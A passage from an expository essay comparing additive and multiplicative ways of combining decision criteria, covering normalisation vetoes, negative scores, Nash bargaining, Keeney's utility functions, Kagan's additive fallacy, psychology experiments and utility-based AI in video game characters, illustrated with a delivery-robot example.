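where $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values among the options. The best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however good the worst one is. Tofallis gives the example of schools with class sizes from 28 to 33, a small difference that this method stretches over the whole scale. In a product, the school with 33 pupils per class would be out of consideration altogether.

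The same thing can happen to the robot. Suppose it has two new routes, and the safety score is the probability of finishing the trip without an incident. Route D has a speed of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.90, and route E has a speed of 0.5 and a safety score of 0.95. The products are 0.81 and 0.475, so D wins. Min-max normalisation turns the safety scores into 0 and 1, so D's product becomes 0 and E wins. Adding a third route with a safety score of 0.60 raises D's normalised score to 0.857 and its product to 0.77, so D wins again. This removes the veto on D, even though the robot would never take the third route.

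When 0 marks the least preferred option on each scale, every consideration on which the options differ gives at least one of them a zero. With many considerations and few options, few or none may have a nonzero product. Wolfert (2026), in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, uses such scales to score four designs on functionality, footprint and cost, with weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The first design scores 100, 0 and 90, and the third scores 20, 45 and 55. Under a weighted sum the first design gets 85 and the third gets 40. Under a weighted product the third design wins, because each of the others has a 0 on at least one consideration. The first design loses because of its 0 on footprint, which carries a tenth of the weight, and that 0 doesn't mean that its footprint is unacceptable.

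Shortlisting can make this worse. In an example that Tofallis takes from the literature, five candidates have scores on four attributes:

| Candidate | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 180 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 140 | 98 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 155 | 100 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 155 | 95 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 160 | 90 |

An employer who divides each column by its maximum and adds up the results ranks the five candidates 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If the employer drops the last two and recalculates, the order of the other three reverses to 3, 2, 1. Multiplying the same figures puts candidate 3 first both times, because dividing a column by its maximum only changes its unit. With min-max normalisation, the product does worse than the sum. On the full list, candidates 1 and 3 tie for first and the others get 0. On the shortlist, each of the three candidates is lowest on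 some attribute, so all of them get 0.

Wong, Das and Dhami (2026) use min-max normalisation in *The Token Efficiency Index* to rate 39 organisations on how economically they use AI models. Their index has three components, including the share of an organisation's usage that goes to expensive models. The simplest version takes the arithmetic mean, so finishing last on one component lowers an organisation's score by at most a third of the maximum. They also try a geometric mean, with a floor of $10^{-9}$ in place of zero. An organisation at the floor on one component and perfect on the other two would score 0.001, which is effectively a veto.

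An analyst can avoid these vetoes by fixing the ends of the scale in advance. Welsch notes that with outside reference values, such as environmental standards, a new observation doesn't change the old scores, but he considers the choice of those values arbitrary too. For a product, the lower end matters most, and the analyst should set it at a level that would justify rejecting an option.

### Negative scores

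Multiplying negative scores can rank worse options above better ones. An option that scores −2 and −3 has a product of 6 and beats one that scores 1 and 4. When only one factor is negative, improving any other factor lowers the product. If safety is −0.1, raising speed from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the product from −0.05 to −0.09. A weighted product with a negative factor often has no real value, because a weight of 0.5 means taking a square root, and the square root of a negative number isn't real.

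Wolfert gives a formula for the weighted geometric mean that takes the absolute value of each score first. This makes the formula computable, but a job that does serious harm then scores as well as one that does an equal amount of good.

A more careful formula doesn't solve the problem either. When safety is negative, the total could be divided by speed instead of multiplied by it, so that more speed brings the total closer to zero. But then the total falls without limit as speed drops toward zero, while the total for two negative scores should approach a finite value, so the two don't meet at zero speed. The problem is general. Weymark and Tsui proved that once utilities can be negative as well as positive, the only continuous rankings that satisfy Weak Pareto and don't depend on the unit used for each person's utility are those that follow one person's utility and disregard everyone else's.

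Adding a constant to make all the scores positive moves the zero, so it can reverse the ranking. It also changes the character of the rule. For a large constant $b$,

$$\ln(x + b) \approx \ln b + \frac{x}{b}$$

so a product of shifted scores ranks options almost as a sum does. If the robot adds 5 to every score, the products are 180.0 for route A, 179.9 for C and 175.6 for B. That is the order under the arithmetic mean, with the route through the crowd in first place.

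A standardised score, or z-score, is an option's raw score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. Zero therefore means average and every option below average has a negative score, so z-scores can be used in a sum but not in a product.

### Nash's bargaining solution

Subtracting a fixed reference point can also create a true zero, which puts the differences on a ratio scale even when the original values are not on one. Roberts and colleagues therefore appear to be mistaken when they say that one climate policy might achieve a 10% larger temperature decrease than another in Fahrenheit but not in Celsius. A decrease is the difference between two temperatures, so the 32-degree offset cancels and only the factor of 1.8 remains, which doesn't change the percentage.

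John Nash used this fact in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Two people can reach any of several agreements, and if they fail to agree, each is left with a known outcome, the disagreement point. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be their utilities from an agreement, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ their utilities if they fail to agree. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

among those that leave neither of them worse off than $d_1$ and $d_2$. That restriction matters, because two losses would multiply to a positive number.

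Nash measured utility by people's choices between gambles, which fix neither the zero nor the unit. Replacing $u_1$ by $a u_1 + b$ also replaces $d_1$ by $a d_1 + b$, so the $b$ cancels and the gain becomes $a(u_1 - d_1)$. The $a$ multiplies every product equally. One of Nash's conditions was that the result must not depend on the choice of zero or unit. The others were that no available agreement is better for both people than the chosen one, that people in identical positions get the same, and that removing agreements nobody chose doesn't change the result. He proved that only the product meets all of these conditions.

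Suppose two people are dividing $100, their utility is the amount of money they get, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. If the first person gets $x$ dollars, the product $x(100 - x)$ is largest at an even split. If the first person has another offer worth $40, the product becomes $(x - 40)(100 - x)$ and the first person gets $70. Moving the zero changes the result, but this time for a good reason, because the first person now has less to lose by walking away. Counting the second person's share in cents doesn't change the split. If they maximised the sum of the gains instead, counting that share in cents would give the second person everything.

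Each party has a veto, which reflects their real ability to refuse an agreement. An agreement that leaves one of them at the disagreement point has a product of zero, so it ranks below any agreement from which both gain.

Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended the Nash product from bargaining to social choice in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979). They multiplied everyone's gains over a reference state that is worse for every person than any of the real options. In a negotiation, the reference point is what each party gets if there is no deal, but here somebody has to choose it. If the chosen state is far worse than all the real options, everyone's gain is large under every option, and the product ranks the options almost as a weighted sum would.

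### The case for adding only

Wolfert argues that multiplying preferences is never legitimate, because a preference is a comparison between options and so has no absolute zero. On this view, even a score from 0 to 100 only records differences. Wolfert draws on Jonathan Barzilai's theory of which mathematical operations preferences permit, and concludes that the only valid way to rank options is to convert the scores on each consideration to z-scores and take their weighted sum.

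If every zero is arbitrary, the objection to products is correct, because moving a zero can reverse a product's ranking. The example of the four designs illustrates this fairly. But the results of Ebert and Welsch also count against Wolfert's alternative. When each consideration has its own arbitrary zero and unit, converting the scores can change a weighted sum's ranking too, and only ranking by a single consideration avoids the problem. Wolfert's rule appears to avoid it because the rule recalculates the zero and unit from the list of options, whereas Ebert and Welsch require the ranking of two options to depend only on those two options' scores.

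The rule therefore has the defect that Tofallis found in shortlists. In one of Wolfert's own examples, four options have scores for quality, safety and reliability, with weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25:

| Option | Quality | Safety | Reliability | Sum of z-scores | Without option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.54 | −0.74 | −0.56 |
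| 4 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.09 | – |

Wolfert's rule picks option 1, which has the lowest scores for both safety and reliability. The quality scores are close together, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies option 1's lead. Option 4's high safety score increases the standard deviation for safety, which shrinks the differences between the other options. If option 4 drops out, the same gap in safety counts for more than two and a half times as much, and option 2 wins. The weighted product picks option 2 with or without option 4.

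With only two options, the z-scores are always 1 and −1, so the full weight of each consideration goes to whichever option is better on it, regardless of the size of the difference. Wolfert compares a job that scores 15 for growth and pays €50,000 with one that scores 20 and pays €45,000. Growth has a weight of 0.6, so the second job wins, and it would still win if the first job paid €5 million.

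The premise is too broad, because masses, class sizes and probabilities have true zeros. Wolfert could fairly reply that a person's preference over class sizes has no zero of its own, since a quantity can be absent without its desirability being zero. But a reference point can give preferences a zero, as in Nash's solution, where the parties know what happens if they don't agree. For the robot, the reference point might be staying where it is. If its scores measure how much better each route is than not moving, a score of 0 means the same thing whichever other routes are on the list.

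## When considerations should be multiplied

Even when every score has a true zero, a decision-maker needs a reason to multiply the scores instead of adding them. The scores might be probabilities, the result might be a product of its causes, or multiplying might match the decision-maker's preferences.

### Chances of meeting every requirement

Suppose the delivery robot must arrive on time, keep enough charge to return and finish without an incident. If it has a 0.9 chance of meeting each requirement, and the three are independent, its chance of meeting all of them is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Independence means that learning whether the robot met some of the requirements does not change its chance of meeting the others. If the robot cannot meet one requirement, its chance of meeting all three is 0, so the veto follows from treating each score as the probability of meeting a necessary requirement.

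This reading also fixes every weight, since each exponent must be 1. Squaring a chance gives the chance of meeting the same requirement on two independent trips, which is not what the designer wanted to know. The geometric mean, at 0.9, would overstate the chance of success.

Without independence, the robot's success rate can lie anywhere between two limits. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) state in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* that the probability of A and B cannot exceed the probability of either, so the robot can succeed on at most 90% of trips. It reaches that limit if the same trips fail on every requirement. If no trip fails on more than one requirement, the failures add up to 30% and only 70% of trips succeed. For two requirements with chances $p$ and $q$, the upper limit is $\min(p, q)$ and the lower limit is $\max(0, p + q - 1)$. *On the direct scaling approach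 of eliciting aggregated fuzzy information* (Gediga, Düntsch and Adams-Webber, 2004) lists both formulas, along with the product, among early definitions of "and" for statements that are true to a degree.

A shared cause is enough to make the product wrong. Suppose there is a storm on one day in ten. On a calm day the robot has a 0.95 chance of meeting each requirement, and in a storm it has a 0.45 chance, independently in both cases. The overall chance for each requirement is still 0.9, but the chance of meeting all three is

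$$0.9 \times 0.95^3 + 0.1 \times 0.45^3 = 0.781$$

The correlation between any two requirements is only 0.25. With ten requirements, the true chance of meeting them all is 0.539, but multiplying their separate chances gives 0.349.

Correlation can also change which route is best. Route F has a 0.8 chance of arriving on time and a 0.8 chance of keeping enough charge, and any headwind that causes one failure also causes the other, so the two always happen together. Route G has a 0.85 chance of each, independently. The product is 0.64 for F and 0.7225 for G, so the robot takes G, although F succeeds on 80% of trips and G on about 72%.

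The product becomes correct again if the second factor is the chance of meeting the second requirement *given* that the robot has met the first:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

For route F this is $0.8 \times 1$. The designer then has to estimate how the requirements depend on each other and can no longer score each one separately.

The product counts only complete success, but partial success can also have value. If a customer pays \$10 for a punctual delivery and a further \$10 for an undamaged parcel, the expected payment is \$10 times the first chance plus \$10 times the second. This weighted sum is correct however the two are correlated. Also, a score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. A speed score of 0.6 may only mean that the route is 60% as fast as the fastest one. The same caution applies to the rewards that some designers of language models read as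 probabilities.

### Results that are products of their causes

A charity that wants to cure a disease can estimate how many people it would cure in a region by multiplying the number of patients by the share it expects to cure. If it would cure 2% of the million patients in one region and half of the 60,000 in another, it would cure 20,000 people in the first and 30,000 in the second. If a region has no patients, or the charity has no effective treatment, the product is zero.

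Importance weights don't belong in this calculation. If the charity decides that the number of patients matters more, and gives it an exponent of 0.6 and the share an exponent of 0.4, the first region scores about 833 and the second about 558. The charity then chooses the first region, where it will cure fewer people.

Organisations often replace such figures with ratings. If each extra point stands for ten times as many patients, the ratings are logarithms. Adding them is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities, so multiplying the ratings would be a mistake. A rating of 0 on this scale means one patient, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, so it would not justify a veto.

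Effects that occur separately should still be added. If the programme in the first region also cures 5,000 people of another disease, the total is 25,000. Multiplying the two effects would give 100 million, and would give the programme a score of zero if it had no effect on the second disease. The score for an option with several effects should therefore be a sum of products, one for each effect.

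Correlation also matters when the factors are uncertain. Suppose a region has either 10,000 patients or 90,000, with equal probability, and its few clinics could cure 50% in the first case but only 10% in the second. The clinics would cure either 5,000 or 9,000 people, an average of 7,000. Multiplying the average number of patients (50,000) by the average share cured (30%) would give 15,000, more than twice the correct figure.

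### Preferences that fit a sum or a product

Many choices have no causal formula, so the total has to reflect what the decision-maker wants. Economists have shown that the main condition for representing preferences with a sum is preferential independence, which means that any scores two options share must not affect which option is better. For example, if two routes both score 0.8 on safety and the robot prefers the faster one despite its lower battery score, it must still prefer that route when both score 0.3 on safety.

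Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if this holds for every group of considerations, at least three considerations matter, and the preferences are consistent and continuous, then some set of functions $v_j$ makes

$$V = \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j(x_j)$$

rank the options correctly. (With only two considerations, a further condition is necessary.) Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa turned results of this kind into practical procedures in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

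A product of positive scores also meets Debreu's conditions. If two routes have the same safety score, that score multiplies both totals by the same factor and cannot change their order. In log form, the product is the sum above with $v_j(x_j) = w_j \ln x_j$, whereas a weighted sum has $v_j(x_j) = w_j x_j$. Preferential independence is therefore no reason to choose adding over multiplying. The choice still depends on whether the trade-offs stay constant in units or in percentages, which is the question behind Tofallis's test.

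The two rules also differ at zero. If two routes both score 0 on safety, both products are 0, even if one route is faster. The product therefore violates both preferential independence and Strong Pareto. A sum that stays finite at zero still ranks the faster route higher, but it has no veto. It ranks a route with perfect speed and battery scores and a safety score of 0 above a route that scores 0.1 on speed and battery and has a small enough positive safety score.

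### Keeney's multiplicative utility function

Debreu's theorem deals with certain outcomes. Choices between gambles reveal more, because they also show how much the decision-maker minds a bad score when another score is good. Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, introduced a condition called utility independence, which requires that preferences between gambles on some considerations do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, gave conditions under which utility must be either additive or multiplicative. An analyst can check them with questions about trade-offs between two considerations at a time, or gambles on one. The multiplicative form is

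$$1 + K\,U = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \left(1 + K k_j u_j\right)$$

Here $u_j$ runs from 0 for the worst level of consideration $j$ to 1 for the best, and the total utility $U$ also runs from 0 to 1. Each $k_j$ is the utility of an option that is best on $j$ and worst on everything else. An option that is best on everything must have a utility of 1, so $1 + K = \prod_j (1 + K k_j)$. The constant $K$ therefore follows from the $k_j$. If the $k_j$ add up to 1, then $K = 0$ and the utility is the weighted sum $\sum_j k_j u_j$. If they add up to less than 1, $K$ is positive.

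Despite its name, this function is usually part sum and part product. With two considerations, it is

$$U = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + (1 - k_1 - k_2)\,u_1 u_2$$

An option that is worst on the first consideration and best on the second has a utility of $k_2$, so a zero on the first is a veto only if $k_2$ is 0. For a zero on either consideration to be a veto, $k_1$ and $k_2$ must both be 0, which leaves $U = u_1 u_2$ and makes $K$ infinite in the original formula.

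The same thing happens with the robot's original routes if their scores are the $u_j$ and the three $k_j$ are equal:

| $K$ | Each $k_j$ | Route A (1, 1, 0) | Route B (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Route C (0.9, 0.7, 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.650 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.429 | 0.442 | 0.480 |
| 999 | 0.009 | 0.099 | 0.261 | 0.275 |
| 999,999 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.220 | 0.226 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.221 |

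Route A, which goes through the crowd, already ranks last at $K = 7$, but the function does not rule it out. Even at $K = 999$, it ranks above a route that scores 0.4 on every consideration.

An analyst can test whether two considerations should be added by offering someone a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives either the best level of both considerations or the worst level of both. The second gives the best level of one, chosen by the coin, and the worst level of the other. In either toss, each consideration has an even chance of being at its best, so someone with additive utility is indifferent. Under the plain product, the first toss is worth 0.5 and the second is worth 0. Someone with a positive $K$ prefers the first, but the full veto is justified only for a person who sees no value in the second.

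Keeney's conditions suit practical problems with limited ranges, and *Multiplicative Utility Functions* ends with an application to six considerations in the development of Mexico City's airport. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* shows that if utility can rise and fall without limit, either the additive form holds or some preferences reverse. The reversal is a version of the problem with negative scores. When $K$ is positive and $u_j$ is negative enough, the factor $1 + K k_j u_j$ is negative, and improvements elsewhere lower the total.

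### Kagan's additive fallacy

Moral philosophers have had their own argument about adding. It began with a pair of cases from James Rachels, which Brown (2020) retells in *The Significance of Value Additivity*. One man drowns his innocent cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and stands by while he dies. Rachels used the pair to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting die:

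1. The two cases differ only in that one man kills and the other lets die.
2. Neither man acts worse than the other.
3. If killing were worse in itself, it would be worse in every pair of cases that differed only in this way.
4. Killing is therefore no worse in itself than letting die, and it makes no difference in other cases, such as euthanasia.

In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objected that the third premise rests on a hidden assumption that an act's moral status is "the net balance or sum" of the separate effects of its features (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). If killing adds a fixed amount of wrongness, replacing it with letting die must change every total by that amount. A single pair of cases in which killing and letting die are equally wrong would then prove that the amount is zero.

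Kagan objected that other pairs of cases, constructed just as carefully, make killing seem far worse than letting die. If the argument is valid for both kinds of pair, it follows that killing is worse than letting die and also that it isn't. He also questioned the assumption that the features add up, since they might multiply or combine in some other way.

Multiplication alone weakens Rachels's argument less than this suggests. Suppose killing doubles the wrongness of an act, and legitimate self-defence multiplies it by 0. Killing and letting die are then equally acceptable in self-defence, even though killing is worse elsewhere, so comparing two self-defence cases would not show whether the distinction matters in general. But neither drowning case contains a zero, since both men act terribly, and when all the other factors are positive, doubling one always changes the product. Someone defending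 the view that killing is worse therefore needs a rule under which the men's murderous intent makes the distinction irrelevant in these cases, such as one where the lowest score sets the total.

The rival pairs are still in dispute. Scott Hill's *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* contrasts his own cases, in which killing seems worse, with those of Rachels and later Kopeikin, in which it does not. Hill holds that at least one of the two intuitions must be mistaken, and each side has an explanation of the other's error. On Kagan's view, both could be right, because the effect of killing may depend on the rest of the case.

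Jonathan Dancy developed an account of this kind of dependence in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but if someone extracted it by force, it may be no reason at all. Dancy calls the use of force a disabler because it cancels the reason to keep the promise without being a reason against keeping it. In a scoring system, a disabler is a gate on one reason, and the other reasons keep their weight. Suppose the promise counts 5 in favour of an act, a friend's benefit counts 3 in favour, and the effort it takes counts 4 against. The total is 4, and a disabler on the promise reduces it to −1. A gate on the total would reduce it to 0, wrongly removing the effort as well as the promise.

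Someone who defends adding reasons can accept this example and say that the disabler first determines how much each reason weighs, and the weights then add up as before. They can also reply that the real reason was the fact of having promised freely, not the promise itself, and that this fact carries the same weight wherever it occurs. Both replies preserve the sum, but they give up the idea that a person can weigh each simple fact without looking at the others.

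Brown offers a more formal defence, and argues that Kagan's target is only a naive version of additivity. In the naive version, the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y. Since "X and X" is the same as X, the value of X must then be twice itself, so it is zero, and nothing has any value. The mistake is to count whatever X and Y have in common twice. Brown's corrected rule is

$$v(X \text{ and } Y) = v(X) + v(\text{not-}X \text{ or } Y)$$

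where the last term is the largest part of "X and Y" that does not overlap with X.

Brown tests the rule on a view inspired by Kant, that happiness makes things better when a person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. This view conflicts with the naive rule, under which happiness must add the same value in both cases. Under the corrected rule, happiness adds the proposition "happy or not virtuous" to virtue and "happy or virtuous" to vice. These propositions can have different values, so the view is consistent with adding.

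This preserves additivity but removes most of its content. Brown shows that the corrected rule places almost no limits on the value of whole situations, so it can't support premise 3. It also gives a robot's designer no reason to score speed and safety separately and add the results. Brown thinks additivity is a substantive claim only when the parts can exist on their own, as a pedal can without a bicycle. The charity's two effects meet this condition, since the charity could cure either disease without curing the other.

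### How people combine considerations

Psychologists have also tested which rule people's judgements follow. In *The Use of Nonlinear, Noncompensatory Models in Decision Making*, Hillel Einhorn (1970) wanted to model people who reject an option if it falls short on any one consideration. He approximated this with a smooth formula, which Ogilvie (1978) gives in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*. The logarithm of the judgement is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, so the judgement is a weighted product of the scores. Einhorn reported that this model and a second nonlinear one fitted certain decision data better than a weighted sum did.

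Later results were less clear. In experiments Einhorn published in 1971, business and engineering students chose among jobs described by two, four or six attributes, and the product predicted their choices better than the sum. When university staff and graduate students judged applicants for graduate school, the two rules did equally well. Ogilvie asked people to predict the job performance of 40 graduates from six scores each, and the sum generally fitted their predictions better. In one experiment, the two rules fitted equally well when the instructions emphasised the consequences of a bad decision, but a second experiment did not replicate this. Ogilvie fitted the product to the logarithms of the ratings and the sum to the ratings themselves, so the two measures of fit are not strictly comparable.

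A weighted sum can fit people's judgements well even if they don't combine scores by adding. Ogilvie cites work showing that such a sum approximates almost any rule under which higher scores lead to higher judgements. For example, earlier researchers had found that a sum best described Paul Meehl's data on clinicians who judged patients from personality tests, but *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reports a better fit from models that also take account of how widely each patient's scores are spread.

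Hans-Jürgen Zimmermann and Peter Zysno studied the question using fuzzy sets, which objects can belong to by degrees. Zimmermann's *Fuzzy Set Theory—and Its Applications* (2001) describes a 1979 experiment in which 60 students in Aachen rated 20 objects as metallic objects, as containers and as metallic containers, for which German has a single word. The researchers then tried to predict the third rating from the first two. Multiplying the two ratings gave predictions that were too low by 0.134 on average, and taking the lower rating gave predictions that were too low by 0.052, so they rejected both methods. A baking tin, for example, scored 0.908 as a metallic object and 0.419 as a container, but 0.517 as a metallic container, which is above the lower of the first two ratings. A nail scored 1 as a metallic object, 0 as a container and 0 as a metallic container. The ratings were on an interval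 scale, whose zero point is arbitrary, so the product's failure may partly reflect where the zeros were.

In 1980, Zimmermann and Zysno ran a second study that avoided the words "and" and "or", in case they pushed people towards a particular rule. The formula that performed best was a weighted geometric mean of two quantities, the product and a fuzzy version of "or":

$$(xy)^{\gamma}\,\bigl(1 - (1-x)(1-y)\bigr)^{1-\gamma}$$

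The "or" part lets a high score make up for a low one, but a zero still makes the total zero as long as $\gamma$ is positive. Gediga and colleagues re-analysed the data, which included ratings of how close tiles came to an ideal tile, and found that other rules did about as well:

| Rule | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and Zysno's formula | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Product raised to a fitted power | 87.2% | 93.9% |
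| Weighted sum of the lower and higher score | 94.2% | 92.4% |

The figures are the share of the variation that each rule explains. The fitted power in the first data set was 0.494, almost exactly the 0.5 that gives the geometric mean of two scores. But the rules differ on vetoes. If one score is 0 and the other is 1, the first two rules give 0, while the last gives 0.326 with the weights fitted to the first data set. A close fit over the whole range therefore doesn't show whether people treat a zero as a veto.

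The original analysis also used average ratings, which can hide how individuals judge. Suppose one person scores an object 0.9 and 0.1, a second scores it 0.1 and 0.9, and both give two thirds of the weight to the lower score. Each person's overall score is 0.367. But both average scores are 0.5, so applying the same rule to them predicts 0.5.

Gediga and colleagues found such a difference in their own experiment. They showed 60 students ellipses in various shapes and colours and asked how closely each one matched a green circle. Another 25 students judged red circles. For the green group's averages, the product raised to a power explained 97% of the variation, and the weighted sum of the lower and higher score explained 81%. For individual ratings from both groups, the product explained 48% and the sum 52%.

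In *Fuzzy Concept Combination*, Douven (2021) found stronger support for adding. He analysed the answers of 205 people who rated how far they agreed that various coloured shapes were blue vases. The plain product explained 42% of the variation, Zimmermann and Zysno's formula 64% and a weighted sum 81%. Including an interaction between colour and shape raised the sum's figure to 82%. But unlike the product, the sum could give colour and shape different weights, and colour mattered far more, so the comparison doesn't show how a weighted product would have done.

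Zimmermann and Zysno's 1983 study was closer to a real decision. They worked with 18 credit clerks to draw up a hierarchy of the considerations that make a borrower creditworthy, then prepared 50 fictitious applications for loans of 8,000 marks. The weighted geometric mean was very bad at predicting the clerks' judgements of security from real estate and other property. The formula with the "or" part did best, although the researchers estimated $\gamma$ from the same data. Zimmermann attributes the failure to the geometric mean's fixed degree of compensation. The failure also has a simple causal explanation, which is that savings can secure a loan even if the borrower owns no real estate, whereas being made of metal does not help a nail serve as a container.

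## Multiplied considerations in game characters

Zimmermann and Zysno looked for a formula that matched real people's judgements, but game designers have no such data for an imaginary character. According to *Utility systems*, a chapter of an online text on game design, designers usually can't derive a character's scores from first principles either, so they choose a flexible formula with many parameters and tune it until the character seems to decide well. The most common formula multiplies several scores between 0 and 1. Developers call this approach utility AI. Here a utility is a score for an action, while in most other fields it rates a state of the world.

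In the chapter's example, a hungry character stands in a field with slices of avocado toast and bowls of slop. The score for eating an item is its palatability, 1 for toast and 0.1 for slop, divided by its distance. So the character chooses slop only if the nearest toast is more than ten times as far away as the nearest slop.

### Ranks, bonuses and multipliers in GAIA

Kevin Dill's Game AI Architecture (GAIA) controls characters in military training simulations. Dill, Pursel and colleagues (2012), in *Design Patterns for the Configuration of Utility-Based AI*, describe how it selects an option. A consideration in GAIA is a piece of code that examines one aspect of the situation, and designers assemble every option from a stock of only 16 types. Each consideration returns a rank $R_i$, a bonus $B_i$ and a multiplier $M_i$. The program combines them into a rank and a weight for the option:

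$$\text{rank} = \max(R_1, \dots, R_n), \qquad \text{weight} = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} B_i\right)\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} M_i\right)$$

(This weight belongs to the option as a whole, and has nothing to do with the importance weights of earlier sections.) The program then selects in four steps:

1. It removes every option with a weight of 0.
2. It finds the highest rank among the remaining options and removes those with a lower rank.
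3. It removes options whose weight is far below the best remaining weight.
4. It picks one of the rest at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

Suppose the character is a village baker. Tending the counter has a weight of 1, which is GAIA's default. Sweeping the floor gets a bonus of 1 for crumbs and 2 for muddy footprints, and a multiplier of 0.5 because the baker is tired, so its weight is $(1 + 2) \times 0.5 = 1.5$. If both options have the same rank, the baker sweeps with a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%. Without crumbs, the first bonus is 0, but the footprints still give sweeping a weight of 1. If the broom is missing, a multiplier of 0 rules out sweeping, however dirty the floor is.

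When the choice is random, an option that should never be chosen needs a weight of zero, not just a very small one. If the program decides ten times a second, an option with a weight of 0.001 will be chosen over one with a weight of 1 about 36 times an hour. The third step is meant to prevent such choices, which would look stupid, but its cutoff can also remove options that should stay. In a case adapted from Dill and colleagues, a party guest should look at the host twice as often as at the 40 other guests put together. Each of those guests then has only 1/80 of the host's weight, so a cutoff at 20% of the best weight removes all 40, and the character looks only at the host.

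### Opt Out and Opt In

Dill and colleagues call a multiplier of 0 the Opt Out pattern. Each Opt Out consideration returns 0 if its condition fails, so an option can be chosen only if all the conditions hold (a logical "and"). Before closing the shop, for instance, the baker must have the key, and the last customer must have left.

The Opt In pattern works as a logical "or" for options that need only one of several reasons. It relies on ranks, which put some options strictly ahead of others. The designer gives a default option, such as tending the counter, a rank of 0, and gives closing the shop a base rank of −1. Three more considerations each return a rank of 10 when their condition is true: it is dark, a storm is coming, or the shelves are empty. An option takes the highest rank its considerations return, so any one of these conditions raises closing the shop to 10.

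With both patterns in place, the baker closes the shop if at least one reason applies and neither obstacle does. At dusk, with a customer still inside, closing has a rank of 10 and a weight of 0. GAIA removes options with a weight of 0 before it compares ranks, so the baker goes on tending the counter. If it compared ranks first, it would discard tending the counter for its lower rank and be left only with closing, which it can't select.

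The higher rank ensures that the baker closes in the storm. The bonuses could also express an "or", because their sum is positive if any one of them is, but closing would then compete with tending the counter in the random draw, and the baker would sometimes stay open.

Several of GAIA's other patterns are Opt Outs that depend on what the character has already done. Cooldown returns 0 for a fixed or random time after an option ends. Dill and colleagues suggest 20 seconds for each gesture and line of dialogue, so that a character doesn't immediately repeat itself. Do Once always returns 0 after the first use, which suits long, memorable animations. Is Done returns 0 when the character finishes an action, so that the character doesn't get stuck in that action.

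### The Infinite Axis Utility System

Dave Mark designed the Infinite Axis Utility System and presented it with Mike Lewis at the Game Developers Conference in 2015. An axis is a consideration, and the system is called infinite because a designer can add as many as they like. *IAUS*, a manual page from Mark's company, Intrinsic Algorithm, describes a simpler rule than GAIA's. For each action, the program multiplies the scores of all the considerations, and the character takes the action with the highest product.

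Each consideration takes an input, such as a distance or the character's health, and converts it to a score using a formula called a response curve. Intrinsic Algorithm's *Response Curve* lists linear, polynomial, logistic, logit, normal and sine curves, each with four parameters that set its slope, shape and position. The curve determines how fast a need becomes urgent. Dill and colleagues use such formulas in GAIA's considerations, and set the importance of reloading to the cube of the share of ammunition used. It is 0.125 when the magazine is half empty, 0.42 when a quarter of the rounds are left, and 0.8 when two of 28 remain.

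The same input can support opposing actions. In the documentation for EcsRx's *Utility AI Plugin*, a character with 75% health scores 0.75 on being healthy, which favours attacking, and 0.25 on having low health, which favours taking cover.

The program scores an action separately for each possible target. Suppose the baker could greet Anna, greet Ben or bake bread. Anna scores 0.9 for nearness, 0.8 for friendship and 1 for not having been greeted yet, which gives a product of 0.72. Ben is nearer and a better friend, with scores of 0.95 and 0.9, but the baker has just greeted him, so his third score is 0, which makes his product 0. Baking scores 0.7 for the oven's heat and 0.9 for the need for bread, which gives 0.63. The baker greets Anna, then bakes. If the program chose the action before the target, it would have to score greeting without specifying whether the greeting was for Anna or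 Ben.

Designers need to decide for each curve whether its lowest output should be a veto. The EcsRx documentation also suggests a steeper curve for low health, which treats anything above 50% as fine and scores it 0. If that score is multiplied with the others, a character with 60% health never takes cover, even under heavy fire. The opposite mistake is to expect a veto from a logistic curve, which approaches 0 without reaching it. The curve $1/(1 + e^{-10(x - 0.5)})$ gives 0.007 at $x = 0$, and an option with that factor can still win if the other options score lower.

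In *Choosing Effective Utility-Based Considerations*, Lewis describes the decisions of characters in the game *Guild Wars 2: Heart of Thorns*. Some considerations are simple gates, such as a rule against moving when immobilised. Most of the curves come from a small set of presets.

### The number of factors

The delivery robot scored every route on the same three considerations. A game character's options often have different considerations, and different numbers of them. If one option has two factors and another has five, and every factor is 0.8, the products are

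$$0.8^2 = 0.64 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8^5 = 0.328$$

The character prefers the first option, although none of the second option's scores are lower. *Utility systems* points out that adding scores has the opposite bias. Here the sums are 1.6 and 4, so adding would favor the second option.

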